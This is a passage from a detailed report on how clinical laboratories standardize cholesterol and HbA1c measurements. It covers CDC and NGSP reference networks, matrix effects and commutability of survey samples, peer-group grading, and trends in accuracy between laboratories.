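Better machines don't remove bias, however. The Kodak analysers that read 4.9% low were modern. Manufacturers could find such errors by comparing their results on samples with the network's. By 1994, CDC officials estimated that the network had certified 95% of the instrument types most common in American laboratories. The later fall in bias is therefore the part of the improvement that the programme most likely helped cause.

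Average bias may also have fallen because biased methods left the market, which lowers the average without anyone correcting a calibration. The number of method groups in the surveys that CDC checked fell from 34 in 2000 to 21 in 2006. Hoerger and colleagues, whose study CDC funded, say it is difficult to tell how much of the improvement came from the CDC programmes. Following each method's bias before and after its first certificate would give a better answer than comparing yearly averages.

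### HDL, LDL and desk-top analysers

Total cholesterol is the easiest cholesterol test to standardize because it measures one substance that a chemist can purify and weigh. Doctors also want to know how much cholesterol is in high-density lipoprotein (HDL) and how much is in low-density lipoprotein (LDL), two kinds of particle that carry it in the blood. More HDL cholesterol goes with a lower risk of heart disease, and more LDL cholesterol with a higher risk.

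To measure HDL cholesterol, a laboratory must first separate the HDL from the other particles. In CDC's reference method, a chemist spins the serum in an ultracentrifuge for 18 hours to remove the lightest particles, then adds heparin and manganese to make the LDL clump and settle out. The chemist uses the Abell-Kendall method to measure the cholesterol that remains. No one can weigh out pure HDL cholesterol as a standard, so the result depends partly on the separation method.

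Laboratories had more trouble with HDL than with total cholesterol. In 1994 the government's proficiency limit for HDL was 30% either way, so a laboratory could pass while reporting anything from about 25 to 45 mg/dL for a true value of 35. In 2008 CAP started a survey with samples designed to behave like patients' serum. In 2009, according to Hoerger and colleagues, at least 98.6% of the laboratories were within 10% of the target for total cholesterol on each of three samples. For HDL, with a wider limit of 13%, 96.6% and 91.8% passed on two samples, but only 77.4% passed on the one with the lowest concentration, 33.9 mg/dL. Accuracy matters most at low HDL because it marks a higher risk.

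Most laboratories did not measure LDL directly but calculated it by the Friedewald formula, in mg/dL:

LDL = total cholesterol − HDL − (triglycerides ÷ 5)

The formula is unsuitable when triglycerides, another kind of blood fat, reach 400 mg/dL, and the patient has to fast before the test. The formula also combines the errors of all three measurements. Suppose a patient has total cholesterol of 200, HDL of 50 and triglycerides of 150, which gives an LDL of 120. If the laboratory reads total cholesterol 3% high and HDL 5% low, the calculated LDL is 128.5, about 7% too high.

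The same errors matter more when LDL is low. For a treated patient with total cholesterol of 130, HDL of 50 and triglycerides of 150, the true LDL is 50, but the laboratory would report 56.4, about 13% too high. Doctors now aim for much lower LDL levels than they used to, but AACC notes that the performance limits for laboratories have not changed to match. CDC does not set those limits.

Small desktop analysers in doctors' offices and at health fairs were another weak point in the early 1990s. GAO summarises a 1990 study in which Kaufman and colleagues tested five of them under tightly controlled conditions. Two, the Kodak DT-60 and the Abbott Vision, had a total cholesterol bias below 2% and a CV of 2.5% or less. The other three had biases of 5.2% to 10.4%, and two had CVs above 10%. Even the Vision read 29.7% high on the sample with the lowest HDL. DuPont's Analyst read total cholesterol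 about 10% high and HDL 10% to 13% low. These errors added up in the Friedewald formula, making its calculated LDL more than 17% too high at the two higher concentrations.

The kind of blood sample also mattered. In a 1993 study by Miller and colleagues, the QuickRead analyser was 18.4% too high on finger-prick blood but 1.8% too high on plasma from a vein. No device in the study met both the bias and CV recommendations. McKenney and Miller found that a home test kit had an average bias within 3%, but that 18% to 20% of its results were more than 8.9% from the reference value. These results are over 30 years old, and desk-top devices have improved since. However, the portable analyser whose evaluation reported a bias of −0.4% had a CV of 3.6%, which would exceed the 3% limit.

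### Who pays for the reference system

NHLBI helped fund the Lipid Standardization Program for about 50 years, but stopped in 2008 to save money. The programme and the network together cost about $1.7 million a year. Hoerger and colleagues, who did a cost-benefit study in response, warned that the programmes might not be able to continue in the same form. They expected test results to drift from the true values if the programmes closed, but thought bias was unlikely to return to its 1980 level.

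CDC kept the programmes going with its own funds. It published a new protocol for manufacturers in 2022, and it still describes the Lipid Standardization Program as having quarterly surveys and annual certificates. The description doesn't include a budget or the number of participants, so it is unclear how secure the programme is in 2026.

The reference method may change. CDC's *Lipids Reference Laboratory* lists a 2011 paper in which CDC chemists proposed a new reference procedure for cholesterol that uses isotope dilution mass spectrometry, the technique behind NIST's method. If the new procedure agrees with NIST's, its results will be about 1.5% lower than Abell-Kendall results. CDC would then have to convert the new results to the Abell-Kendall scale, or doctors would compare slightly lower numbers with cutpoints based on the older method.

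## Why did the survey samples themselves give misleading results?

CDC built its cholesterol programme around fresh patient samples because processed serum gave wrong readings on many newer analysers. Survey organisers still used processed serum because fresh serum spoils, one donor supplies only a little, and few donors have the very high or very low values that a survey needs. According to the College of American Pathologists (2003), manufacturers usually collected plasma at donor centres, turned it into serum in large batches, removed impurities, and added back concentrates, some not of human origin, of the substances that laboratories would measure. They also freeze-dried many samples, and the laboratory added water before testing.

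In chemistry, a sample's matrix is everything in it except the substance being measured. A matrix effect is a change in the measured value caused by the matrix, or by what processing did to the matrix, when the amount of the substance stays the same.

### Freeze-dried serum and the enzymatic analysers

One of the first tasks of the early cooperative cholesterol programme was to test whether freeze-dried human serum would work as a reference material. Morris reports that it worked well as long as routine laboratories used chemical methods. The solvent step in a method like Abell-Kendall leaves most of the matrix behind.

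The enzyme tests that came later have no such step, so the result changes if anything in the processed serum slows the enzymes, or clouds the liquid and blocks some of the light. Calibrating these tests with freeze-dried material made patients' results inaccurate.

*Minimizing interlaboratory variation in routine assays of serum cholesterol* describes a Dutch survey of 138 laboratories from the period when both enzymatic and non-enzymatic methods were in use. The organisers posted three calibrators made from pooled human serum, with values from the Abell-Kendall method, and five control serums. Calibrating with the pooled serum cut the standard deviation between laboratories by at least half. However, the study reports improved accuracy for the non-enzymatic methods, which suggests that a shared calibrator can bring laboratories closer to one another without bringing all of them closer to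 the true value.

### Two studies with CDC

GAO describes two studies from 1993 that tested survey material alongside fresh serum. In one, CAP and CDC had 997 laboratories measure a fresh-frozen serum and a freeze-dried survey sample at the same time. This study produced the earlier comparison of 37 combinations of instrument and reagent, 26 of which (70%) had calibration that differed significantly from the reference method. GAO concludes that 70% of enzymatic methods were subject to matrix effects, but a calibration error affects patients' results as well as survey results. Better evidence about the survey material is that 92% to 93% of results met the 8.9% goal after the investigators adjusted for matrix effects, although GAO gives no matching figure for the unadjusted results.

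*Matrix effects on proficiency testing materials*, a study by Naito, Kwak and colleagues in Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals, separated laboratory error from error caused by the survey material more clearly. It used 112 laboratories that CDC had already standardized to within 3% of its reference method on fresh serum. Each laboratory received fresh serum and CAP's 1990 survey material by overnight mail and measured both three times in a single run. Since the laboratories measured the fresh serum accurately, any bias on the survey material had to come from the material.

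| Instrument group | Laboratories | Bias on survey material | Reading if the sample holds 200 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont Dimension | 7 | −8.9% | 182 |
| Beckman CX4, CX5, CX7 | 12 | −5.5% | 189 |
| Instrumentation Laboratory Monarch | 5 | −3.1% | 194 |
| Baxter Paramax | 7 | −2.4% | 195 |
| Abbott Spectrum, EPX | 5 | −0.3% | 199 |
| Hitachi/BMD | 10 | +0.4% | 201 |
| Technicon SMAC, RA | 10 | +1.3% | 203 |
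| Kodak Ektachem | 47 | +4.4% | 209 |

Two hospitals that agreed on every patient could therefore report 182 and 209 for the same survey sample. The seven DuPont laboratories had an average error of −8.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.6%. If their errors followed a normal distribution, about a quarter of such laboratories would have exceeded the legal limit of 10% while reporting accurate results to patients.

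Matrix effects can also hide a real error or make it appear to run in the opposite direction. In the CAP and CDC study, the Kodak analysers read fresh serum 4.9% low. If the +4.4% matrix effect from the VA hospitals applied to the same machines, they would have read the survey material only about 0.5% low. The DuPont Dimension read fresh serum 2.2% high, so with a matrix effect of −8.9% it would have read survey material about 7% low. A manufacturer that raised its calibration to compensate would have pushed patients' results to almost 10% too high. These calculations combine figures from two studies that used different materials, so they only illustrate the risk. Horowitz and Roberts, in *Proficiency Testing*, describe a real case involving creatinine, a blood test of kidney function. A group of laboratories averaged well within 5% of the true value on conventional survey samples but about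 8% high on fresh-frozen serum.

### What commutability means

Chemists at the New York State Department of Health introduced the word commutability for this problem in 1973, according to a podcast from the journal Clinical Chemistry (2020). Miller, Schimmel and colleagues (2018), in *IFCC Working Group Recommendations for Assessing Commutability Part 1*, define it as a property of a reference material that depends on how closely its results agree with those for patient samples when two or more methods measure both. They wrote for a working group of the International Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine (IFCC).

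A material is commutable for two methods if their results are related in the same way on the material as on patients' samples. The methods don't have to agree, but if one gives results 2% higher than the other on patients' samples, it should also give results about 2% higher on the material. A material can be commutable for one pair of methods and not for another, as the table above suggests, so no one can certify a material as commutable in general.

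To test whether a material is commutable, a chemist measures it and a set of fresh patient samples by two methods. In the traditional procedure, from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), the chemist fits a line through the patients' results and draws a band around it that should contain 95% of patients. The material counts as commutable if its result falls inside the band.

Suppose method A is the reference method and method B is an enzymatic one. Patients who have 200 mg/dL by method A average 204 by method B, and 95% of them fall between 196 and 212. A freeze-dried material that measures 200 by method A measures 194 by method B. Method B therefore reads 2% high for patients but 3% low for the material. Because 194 is outside the 95% range for patients, the material is not commutable.

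### A calibrator that makes a method worse

Suppose the manufacturer of method B uses this material as a calibrator anyway. The material is labelled 200, but the analyser reads 194, so the manufacturer multiplies every result by 200/194, or about 1.031.

| Sample | Method A | Method B before | Method B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrator | 200 | 194 | 200 |
| Patient 1 | 200 | 204 | 210 |
| Patient 2 | 230 | 235 | 242 |

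The two methods now agree exactly on the calibrator, but the bias on patients' samples has grown from 2% to about 5%. Patient 2, whose true value is 230, now gets a result above the 240 cutpoint. The traceability chain looks complete on paper because a reference method assigned the calibrator's value. The manufacturer's records would not reveal the error, because only a comparison on patients' samples can show it.

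### The 2018 recommendations

A weakness of the CLSI test is that a poor method makes it easier to pass, because the band widens as patients' results scatter more. In the example, patients' results scatter around the line with a standard deviation of about 4 mg/dL. If it were 10 mg/dL, the band would run from about 184 to 224, and the same material would pass with the same error.

In 2018 the IFCC working group proposed a fixed limit instead. Nilsson, Budd and colleagues (2018), in *IFCC Working Group Recommendations for Assessing Commutability Part 2*, compare the bias between two methods on the material with the average bias between them on patients:

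difference in bias = bias on the material − average bias on patients at the same concentration

In the example this is −3% − 2% = −5%. The chemist also estimates the uncertainty of that figure and compares the resulting range with a limit based on how large an error would matter medically. If the uncertainty is 1.5 percentage points either way, the true difference is probably between −3.5% and −6.5%. The material clearly fails if the limit is 2%, but if it is 5% the chemist would need more measurements to decide. When there are more than two methods, Nilsson and colleagues test every pair against the same limit.

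*IFCC Working Group Recommendations for Assessing Commutability Part 3* (Budd, Weykamp and colleagues, 2018) describes a more direct test for calibrators, which checks whether using a material in the calibration chain makes patients' results equivalent across methods. The calibrator in the table above would fail this test.

Whether a survey sample passes can depend on how it is checked. *Comparability of thyroid-stimulating hormone immunoassays using fresh frozen human sera* checked survey samples for a hormone that controls the thyroid gland. They passed for three of seven pairs of tests under the CLSI approach and five of seven under the IFCC approach. The three pairs that passed under CLSI still showed matrix biases of 6.6% to 11.6%. The IFCC limit does not widen as the CLSI band does, but someone has to choose it. *Strengthening the interpretation of longitudinal EQA data*, which used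 survey data up to October 2024, found no universally agreed limits. It set the limit for the matrix effect at 40% to 50% of the total error that the survey allowed, which for sodium came to 1.5%.

Both approaches need a lot of work. *Impact of the manufacturing process on the commutability of erythropoietin control materials* calculated how many samples are needed to test one control material for erythropoietin, a hormone that stimulates red cell production. For an 80% chance of correctly passing a material with a 10% matrix bias when the limit was 20%, the investigators needed 280 measurements with each of three methods, made up of 80 patient samples measured three times and 40 measurements of the material. Investigators may also remove patient samples with obviously outlying results first, as *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration* did for metals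 in blood. The result then applies to typical patients and may not hold for unusual ones.

Commutable material does not prevent interference from other substances in some patients' blood, so the JCTLM, the international committee that lists reference methods and materials, also calls for methods that respond mainly to the substance being measured (JCTLM, 2018).

### Why organisers graded laboratories by peer group

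When matrix effects are large and differ between methods, no single result on a survey sample is right for every method. In a CAP survey of vitamin D described by Horowitz and Roberts, the averages of four groups of laboratories ran from 51 to 120 ng/mL on one conventional sample. On fresh-frozen serum they ran from 24 to 30, and the group that had been highest on the conventional sample was the lowest. Grading everyone against one target on the conventional sample would have failed accurate laboratories. To avoid this problem, organisers turned to peer-group grading.

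A laboratory's result on a survey sample differs from the reference value for three reasons:

result − reference value = method's calibration bias + matrix effect + laboratory's own error

The average of the peer group contains the calibration bias and the matrix effect, and the laboratories' own errors largely cancel out. Subtracting it leaves:

result − peer-group average ≈ laboratory's own error

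Peer-group grading removes the matrix effect, but it also removes the method's calibration bias, and the laboratory can't work out that bias for itself. In an example from the College of American Pathologists, a result is 20 mg/dL from the reference value and random error explains 5. The other 15 could be calibration bias, a matrix effect or both, and only the calibration bias needs correcting.

Comparing laboratories with their peers is still useful, because a laboratory far from its peers has probably let its reagents spoil, neglected its instrument or made a calibration mistake. But the limits are often loose. Horowitz and Roberts list several tests for which a result passes if it is within three standard deviations of the peer average, which about 99% of laboratories achieve, and others with limits of 25% or 30%.

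CAP added a carefully prepared fresh-frozen serum to a survey with more than 7,000 subscribers and graded the results twice, which showed how much peer-group grading can miss. The grade that counted for accreditation used the peer average, and an educational grade used values from reference methods. For albumin, a blood protein, 77% of users of the Abbott Aeroset analyser were outside the limits around the reference value. Three groups of analysers read sodium about 5 to 6 mmol/L too high, and 48% to 88% of the users in each group were outside the limit of 4 mmol/L. The true value was 140.7, so a typical result from these machines was about 146, just above the usual normal range.

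CAP expected this serum to be commutable because of how it was prepared, but the sample could still have caused a small part of these errors, though probably not the largest ones. Testosterone is an even clearer case. In a later CAP survey, the reference value for a sample from a woman was 7.4 ng/dL. Horowitz and Roberts report that two groups of laboratories, using tests cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, averaged 33.4 and 20.2 ng/dL. A laboratory in the first group could match its peers exactly and still report more than four times the true value. The same tests did reasonably well on samples from men, whose testosterone levels are much higher.

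### Fresh samples and what they cost

CAP calls a survey "accuracy-based" if it uses commutable samples and reference values. CAP's fresh-frozen serum was prepared using a modified version of CLSI's *Preparation and Validation of Commutable Frozen Human Serum Pools*, a guideline written for cholesterol. Staff let the donors' blood clot under controlled conditions and froze the serum within about eight hours. They later thawed and pooled the serum, divided it into vials and froze it again, without adding anything.

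Freezing serum can distort results. *Regional interlaboratory standardization of determinations*, a study by a group of laboratories in central Virginia, found matrix biases above 3% for cholesterol in seven of 11 laboratories using pools of frozen serum. The group concluded that it needed never-frozen serum, and at least 23 samples of it to detect a 3% bias reliably. CDC tests each new pool for commutability before using it. For HbA1c, which is inside red cells, CAP's survey instead sends fresh pooled whole blood on cold packs by overnight courier.

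Cholesterol results from accuracy-based surveys are good. The College of American Pathologists (CAP) *Educational Discussion* (2019) reports an average bias of −0.8% and a CV of 2.3% for total cholesterol, each within its 3% limit. Together they give a total error of about 5.3%. In an earlier survey, CAP had proposed a voluntary scale that rated a total error of 3% to 6% as good and less than 3% as excellent, and no method had reached excellent.

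The same 2019 survey found errors in tests that measure LDL cholesterol directly. Their results were 7.0% and 9.0% too high on the two samples with raised triglycerides, and 1.4% too low on the third. Because the samples were close to real serum, the organisers could attribute the errors to the tests, which would have been hard to do with conventional samples. The survey used only three samples, but earlier surveys had shown the same pattern. ADLM (formerly AACC) also warns that direct HDL and LDL tests can be inaccurate for patients with abnormal blood fats.

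Cost and supply keep accuracy-based surveys small. About 150 laboratories took part in CAP's first accuracy-based vitamin D survey. Many laboratories join surveys only because the law requires it, so Horowitz and Roberts expect them to buy the cheapest acceptable product, and the stricter grading may put others off. Some samples are also hard to find. For example, few people have high levels of D2, one of the two forms of vitamin D. The British vitamin D scheme does not add D2 to samples artificially, so it has had to offer fewer high-D2 samples each year. CAP gives volunteers high doses of D2, with ethical approval, and then collects their blood.

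Horowitz and Roberts suggest that not every laboratory needs these expensive samples. A few users of a method can take part in an accuracy-based survey, which shows the method's bias on patients. Everyone else can use ordinary samples to see how far they are from their peers. Adding the two gives an estimate for each laboratory:

laboratory's bias on patients ≈ method's bias on fresh samples + laboratory's difference from its peers

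If a method gives results 5% low on fresh serum, and a laboratory using it is 2% above its peers on ordinary survey samples, the laboratory's results for patients are probably about 3% low. This estimate assumes that the matrix effect is the same for every laboratory in the peer group, which is doubtful where laboratories buy reagents and calibrators from different suppliers for the same analyser. The estimate can't be made for tests that laboratories develop themselves, such as many vitamin D tests, because there is no group of identical methods to compare with. Horowitz and Roberts strongly recommend accuracy-based surveys for those laboratories.

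*Strengthening the interpretation of longitudinal EQA data* tests a cheaper compromise, occasionally adding unprocessed human serum to an ordinary survey. In May 2024 the survey organisers sent out four such samples with two processed ones. This let them estimate the matrix effect for each manufacturer's sodium test and compare those estimates with results from eight surveys between August 2023 and October 2024.

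### When a material proves non-commutable

Nilsson and colleagues consider a material fit for use with any method for which it has been shown to be commutable, even if it fails for others. For those other methods, a manufacturer can calibrate without the material by splitting fresh patient samples with a reference laboratory, as the cholesterol network arranges. A survey organiser can fall back on peer-group grading. Naito and colleagues wanted manufacturers to design instruments and reagents that were less sensitive to the matrix.

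The remaining choice is to correct for the matrix effect. Researchers were already working on correction factors when GAO reported in 1994, and in 2020 the IFCC working group published a fourth article, on correcting the bias from a non-commutable material. In the invented example, method B reads patient samples at 1.02 times the true value and the material at 0.97 times. Dividing 0.97 by 1.02 gives 0.951, so the manufacturer gives the calibrator a value of 190.2 for method B instead of 200. The analyser still reads it as 194, so the manufacturer now lowers every result by 2%, which takes patient 1 from 204 to 200.

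The accuracy of the correction depends on the comparison with patients' samples used to calculate it, and its uncertainty carries over into every later result. Each correction applies to only one material and one method. The College of American Pathologists describes matrix effects as unpredictable for any particular combination of the two, so a manufacturer has to measure the correction again when it changes its reagent or receives a new batch of the material.

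## How did HbA1c results come to be tied to a single clinical trial?

Laboratories that disagreed about cholesterol were trying to measure the same substance, but in the early 1990s laboratories that tested patients with diabetes measured several related substances and reported them under similar names.

### Several tests with similar names

Glucose can attach to haemoglobin at several places. HbA1c is haemoglobin with glucose attached at one of them, the end of the beta chains. HbA1 also includes some other slightly altered forms of haemoglobin. Total glycated haemoglobin includes haemoglobin with glucose attached anywhere on the molecule. Laboratories reported each of these as a percentage, and doctors often called all of them glycohaemoglobin.

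Suppose 7.0% of a patient's haemoglobin is HbA1c and 1.7% is other forms of HbA1. A laboratory that measures HbA1c reports 7.0%, and one that measures all HbA1 reports 8.7%. Both results are correct, but a doctor who sees the 7.0% and later the 8.7% will think the patient's diabetes has got worse.

CAP had to allow for this in its surveys, so it updated its list of methods and began to group results by whether the laboratory measured HbA1, HbA1c or the total (Naito, Goldstein and colleagues, 1991, *Interlaboratory comparison of glycohemoglobin results*). In 1993 only half of the surveyed laboratories reported HbA1c or an equivalent value (Little, 2003, *Glycated Hemoglobin Standardization*).

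Grouping the results did not help laboratories that measured the same form of glycated hemoglobin but calibrated differently. Little, Erhart and colleagues had tried a shared calibrator in *Interlaboratory standardization of glycated hemoglobin determinations* (1986). They used their own research laboratory's liquid chromatography system as the reference and made calibrators from the red cells of people with and without diabetes. This worked for some methods, but later studies with more methods found that it failed for a number of them. NGSP's *Background* attributes the failures to matrix effects in the processed blood.

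### What the DCCT showed

The DCCT, the diabetes trial that ended in 1993, made the disagreement urgent. Its doctors randomly assigned 1,441 people with type 1 diabetes to ordinary treatment or to intensive treatment, which meant at least three insulin injections a day or an insulin pump. HbA1c settled at about 9% with ordinary treatment and about 7% with intensive treatment. Among people who had no eye damage at the start, intensive treatment cut the risk of developing it by about three quarters. Intensive treatment also reduced kidney and nerve damage.

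One central laboratory measured HbA1c for the whole trial, so all the trial's results were on a single scale that other laboratories did not share. In 1994 the American Diabetes Association began recommending specific HbA1c targets, but *Status of Hemoglobin A1c Measurement and Goals for Improvement* (2011) reports that doctors had trouble using them because different measurement methods gave different results.

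The patient in the example has an HbA1c of 7.0%, about the average for the trial's intensive group. A doctor who receives a result of 8.7% from a laboratory that measures HbA1 would probably prescribe more insulin, which could drive the patient's blood glucose dangerously low. If a laboratory's results were two points too low, a patient with the higher risks of the ordinary-treatment group would seem to be doing well.

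In 1998, a second large trial, the United Kingdom Prospective Diabetes Study, reported the same link between HbA1c and complications in people with type 2 diabetes, the more common form (Little and Rohlfing, 2013, *The Long and Winding Road to Optimal HbA1c Measurement*). This meant that many more patients stood to gain from results on the trials' scale.

### Why the trial's own assay became the standard

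In April 1993 the American Association for Clinical Chemistry set up a subcommittee to plan how laboratories could relate their results to those of the DCCT. Its members chose the trial's method as an interim reference rather than wait for chemists to purify HbA1c and develop a better method. The trial's method was still in use because researchers were following the trial's participants in a second study.

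The method uses a column packed with Bio-Rex 70, a resin whose beads carry a negative charge. The chemist breaks open red cells and washes the haemoglobin through the column. HbA1c sticks to the beads less strongly than ordinary haemoglobin does, because the glucose attached to the end of a chain removes some of the positive charge there. HbA1c therefore leaves the column earlier, and a detector measures how much haemoglobin comes out at each stage.

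The column separates haemoglobin by charge, so any other form that leaves at the same time as HbA1c is counted as HbA1c. The trial's numbers are therefore somewhat higher than the true amount. The subcommittee could accept this because the DCCT reported risks in relation to those higher numbers. A laboratory that excluded the other forms would report lower values, and its patients would seem healthier than trial participants with identical blood. CDC kept the Abell-Kendall scale for cholesterol for much the same reason. The interim choice has lasted more than 30 years, although the IFCC has since developed a more specific method.

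### Keeping the scale in place

Chemists can't rebuild the DCCT scale from a pure substance, as they can the cholesterol scale. The DCCT method measures HbA1c together with whatever else leaves the Bio-Rex column with it, and no one can weigh out that mixture. The scale therefore lasts only as long as some laboratories keep running the method and getting the same results.

More than one laboratory runs NGSP, which began work in 1996. The central one is at the University of Missouri, and NGSP's *Administrative Core (NETCORE)* lists back-up laboratories in Yokohama, Japan, and Winterswijk, the Netherlands. In May 2025 the coefficient of variation between these primary laboratories was 1.13%, according to the steering committee's minutes (NGSP, 2025).

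The network also stores frozen whole blood at three HbA1c levels and measures it repeatedly. The first set lasted from 2010 to 2019. Staff began measuring its replacement in 2018, so they had about a year to compare the two. The average CV for these samples was never above 1.5%.

A CV of 1.5% does not rule out a slow drift. If the method's results rose by 0.2% a year for nine years, the drift would add only about 0.5% of scatter, which would be hard to notice within that CV. A comparison with a different method is a better test. The NGSP and IFCC networks measure the same samples twice a year, and the equation that links their results has stayed very stable for more than 20 years. The two networks calibrate differently, so they are unlikely to have drifted together.

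### How a method reaches the DCCT scale

NGSP copied its design from CDC's cholesterol network. A method gets from the factory to the trial's scale in these steps:

1. The central laboratory in Missouri runs the Bio-Rex 70 method and sets the scale.
2. Secondary reference laboratories run faster, modern methods and compare their results with the central laboratory's every month.
3. A manufacturer calibrates its own method, either by changing the values on its calibrators or by applying a conversion equation. A reference laboratory can help.
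4. The manufacturer and a secondary reference laboratory measure the same 40 fresh blood samples.
5. If the results agree closely enough, NGSP certifies the method for one year.
6. CAP posts fresh pooled blood to laboratories in ordinary use and compares their results with NGSP's target values.

NGSP lists 11 secondary reference methods at six institutions in the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and China. Some separate haemoglobin by charge, while others use antibodies, enzymes, or a chemical that binds to the glucose attached to haemoglobin. A fault in one type of method is therefore likely to make its results disagree with the others. In the year to July 2025, the coefficient of variation between the network's laboratories was below 1.5% every month.

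NGSP's *Manufacturer Certification* (2024) sets out the fourth step, in which the manufacturer measures each sample once and the reference laboratory measures it twice. NGSP requires 36 of the manufacturer's 40 results to be within 5% of the reference laboratory's average for that sample. If the average is 7.0%, the manufacturer's result must be between 6.65% and 7.35%. Both send their data to NGSP's administrators, who analyze them.

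CDC's cholesterol protocol sets separate limits for bias and CV, while NGSP limits both with one rule. Suppose a method's results are normally distributed with a CV of 2.5%. The method will pass about 97% of the time if it has no bias, about 48% if it reads 2% high, and about 5% if it reads 3% high. NGSP's older *Manufacturer Certification* packet (2015) required 37 of 40 results within 6%. Under that rule, the method that reads 2% high would have passed about 82% of the time.

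NGSP's rules make it difficult for a manufacturer to keep retrying a biased method until it passes, even when the odds of passing are nearly one in two. After a failure, the manufacturer has to find the cause, describe the correction and explain how it will reach customers who already own the instrument. For a method used at the point of care, such as in a doctor's office, the manufacturer must resubmit with three batches of reagent, all of which must pass. After a second failure, it has to wait a year.

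The administrators also investigate when one result is far out of line. If the blood itself seems to be the reason, the manufacturer submits a replacement sample. The certificate therefore applies to typical blood, and NGSP deliberately excludes samples with unusual forms of haemoglobin.

Laboratories can also seek certification. Research laboratories that take part in clinical trials usually need the stricter Level I certificate, because a small shift in results during a trial could change its outcome. They must have 37 of 40 results within 5%, and then measure ten fresh samples every quarter. The average difference between their results and those of the reference laboratories may not exceed 0.30 percentage points of HbA1c. NGSP's *Obtaining Certification* gives the price as $6,500 a year, compared with $4,500 for a manufacturer or an ordinary laboratory. By mid-2025 NGSP had certified about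 400 methods and 150 laboratories.

### Surveys on fresh blood

A certificate covers one instrument, one batch of reagent and one batch of calibrator, all in peak condition. Hospitals use many batches on many instruments, so NGSP relies on CAP's surveys to find out how certified methods perform in ordinary use.

The College of American Pathologists (CAP) started sending fresh whole blood in a pilot survey in 1996, but it kept grading laboratories against their peers until 2007, when it switched to target values from the NGSP network. CAP's *2021 hemoglobin a1c results* (2021) reports that nine secondary reference laboratories each measured every sample three times on each of two days. This gives 54 results per target, so the targets are quite precise. For a sample in early 2026 with a target of 7.15%, the 95% confidence interval ran from 7.12% to 7.19%.

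NGSP can also withhold a target. For one sample in late 2021, the reference laboratories' results varied so much that NGSP assigned no value. Results from the 3,159 laboratories that tested the sample also varied more than usual, with a CV of 4.0%. A survey that took its target from the participants would still have graded them against their average, 8.32%.

CAP began with a wide limit and narrowed it in stages, while NGSP tightened its certification rule.

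| Date | Who set the limit | Limit | Acceptable results for a target of 7.0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | CAP survey | ±15% | 5.95–8.05% |
| 2008 | CAP survey | ±12% | 6.16–7.84% |
| 2009 | CAP survey | ±10% | 6.30–7.70% |
| 2010 | CAP survey | ±8% | 6.44–7.56% |
| 2011 | CAP survey | ±7% | 6.51–7.49% |
| 2013 or 2014 | CAP survey | ±6% | 6.58–7.42% |
| January 2015 | NGSP certification | 37 of 40 within ±6% | 6.58–7.42% |
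| Current | NGSP certification | 36 of 40 within ±5% | 6.65–7.35% |

NGSP's minutes give both 2013 and 2014 as the start of CAP's ±6% limit. CAP proposed ±5% in 2020, but in July 2025 David Sacks, who chairs NGSP's steering committee, said there were no current plans to adopt it. According to NGSP (2026), laboratories that CAP accredits must still meet ±6%, although US federal rules have allowed ±8% since January 2025.

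The 2007 limit of ±15% did little to separate good laboratories from bad ones. Under it, 99% of laboratories passed, and a patient at 7.0% could have received any result from about 6% to 8%. But starting with such a wide limit allowed CAP to bring in the new targets without failing large numbers of laboratories at once.

### How far results have converged

Little reports that by the end of 2002, 98% of about 2,000 surveyed laboratories gave their results as HbA1c or an equivalent, compared with half in 1993. About 97% used a certified method. That largely solved the problem of different tests under similar names, but large disagreements remained. Most certified methods had a between-laboratory CV below 5%, and their averages could be up to 0.8 percentage points from the target. On a sample of 7.0%, two certified methods could in principle have averaged 6.2% and 7.8%.

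For later years, the averages below come from *College of American Pathologists (CAP) GH5 Survey Data* (Rohlfing, 2026), which lists the CV across all laboratories and methods for every survey sample since 2010.

| Year | Samples | Average CV, all laboratories | Lowest and highest CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 6 | 3.9% | 3.5–4.2% |
| 2014 | 6 | 3.6% | 3.4–3.8% |
| 2016 | 15 | 3.0% | 2.5–3.6% |
| 2018 | 15 | 3.0% | 2.5–3.6% |
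| 2022 | 15 | 2.5% | 2.2–2.8% |
| 2024 | 15 | 2.8% | 2.5–3.0% |
| 2025 | 15 | 2.6% | 2.3–2.8% |
| 2026 (first two surveys) | 10 | 2.7% | 2.5–3.0% |

NGSP's minutes describe a dramatic improvement from 1993 to 2014 and a "more subtle" one since. The CVs suggest that the dramatic improvement lasted longer, because they fell by about a third between 2014 and 2022 before they stopped falling. American guidelines set a goal of a between-laboratory CV below 2.5%. The surveys as a whole met that goal on some samples in 2022 but have mostly missed it since.

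Shared bias has almost disappeared. In 2010 the average of all laboratories was about 0.13 points too high on the two samples with the lowest HbA1c. In the second survey of 2026, with more than 2,500 laboratories, the average was within 0.01 points of the target on all five samples. The target comes from the reference network, not the participants, so this agreement is evidence that the laboratories as a group are on the DCCT scale.

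Little, Rohlfing and Sacks, in *The National Glycohemoglobin Standardization Program*, credit the improvement to NGSP's work with manufacturers and to surveys on whole blood. All three have worked for the programme, and there was no comparison group of countries or manufacturers outside it. Better instruments would have reduced the scatter anyway, as they did for cholesterol, but they would not have moved results onto the DCCT scale. The trial's numbers include material that is not HbA1c, so a manufacturer that made its method more specific and calibrated it with pure HbA1c would have moved away from them. Manufacturers had to match the trial's scale deliberately, and NGSP gave them the means to do it.

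### What separates the methods now

In the second survey of 2026, between 96.8% and 98.8% of laboratories were within 6% of the target on each sample. That is nearly as high as the pass rate in 2007, when the limit was more than twice as wide. The lowest pass rate for any method was 81.3%, compared with 77.3% in Rohlfing's summary of the previous survey. CVs within each method ranged from 0.6% to 4.0% in the table of methods, though Rohlfing's commentary gives the range as 0.9% to 4.4%.

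Some methods still have a clear bias. On the sample with a target of 8.01%, the 32 laboratories using Siemens's Dimension Vista averaged 7.56%, and the 205 using Tosoh's G8 averaged 8.35%. The gaps are smaller at lower values, but they can still affect treatment. On the sample with a target of 6.91%, the G8 averaged 7.17% and two other methods averaged 6.76%, so a patient could be above or below the 7.0% treatment target depending on the instrument.

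Sacks suggested in 2025 that the scatter between laboratories may have reached its floor. The 2026 figures allow a rough check, because the total scatter has two parts:

total CV² = CV between method averages² + average CV² within methods

For the 8.01% sample, weighting each method by its number of laboratories gives a CV of about 1.9% between methods and about 1.9% within methods. Adding their variances gives a total CV of 2.7%, which matches the one Rohlfing reports. Calibration differences between methods therefore account for half of the variance on that sample and a little over a third on the 5.79% sample.

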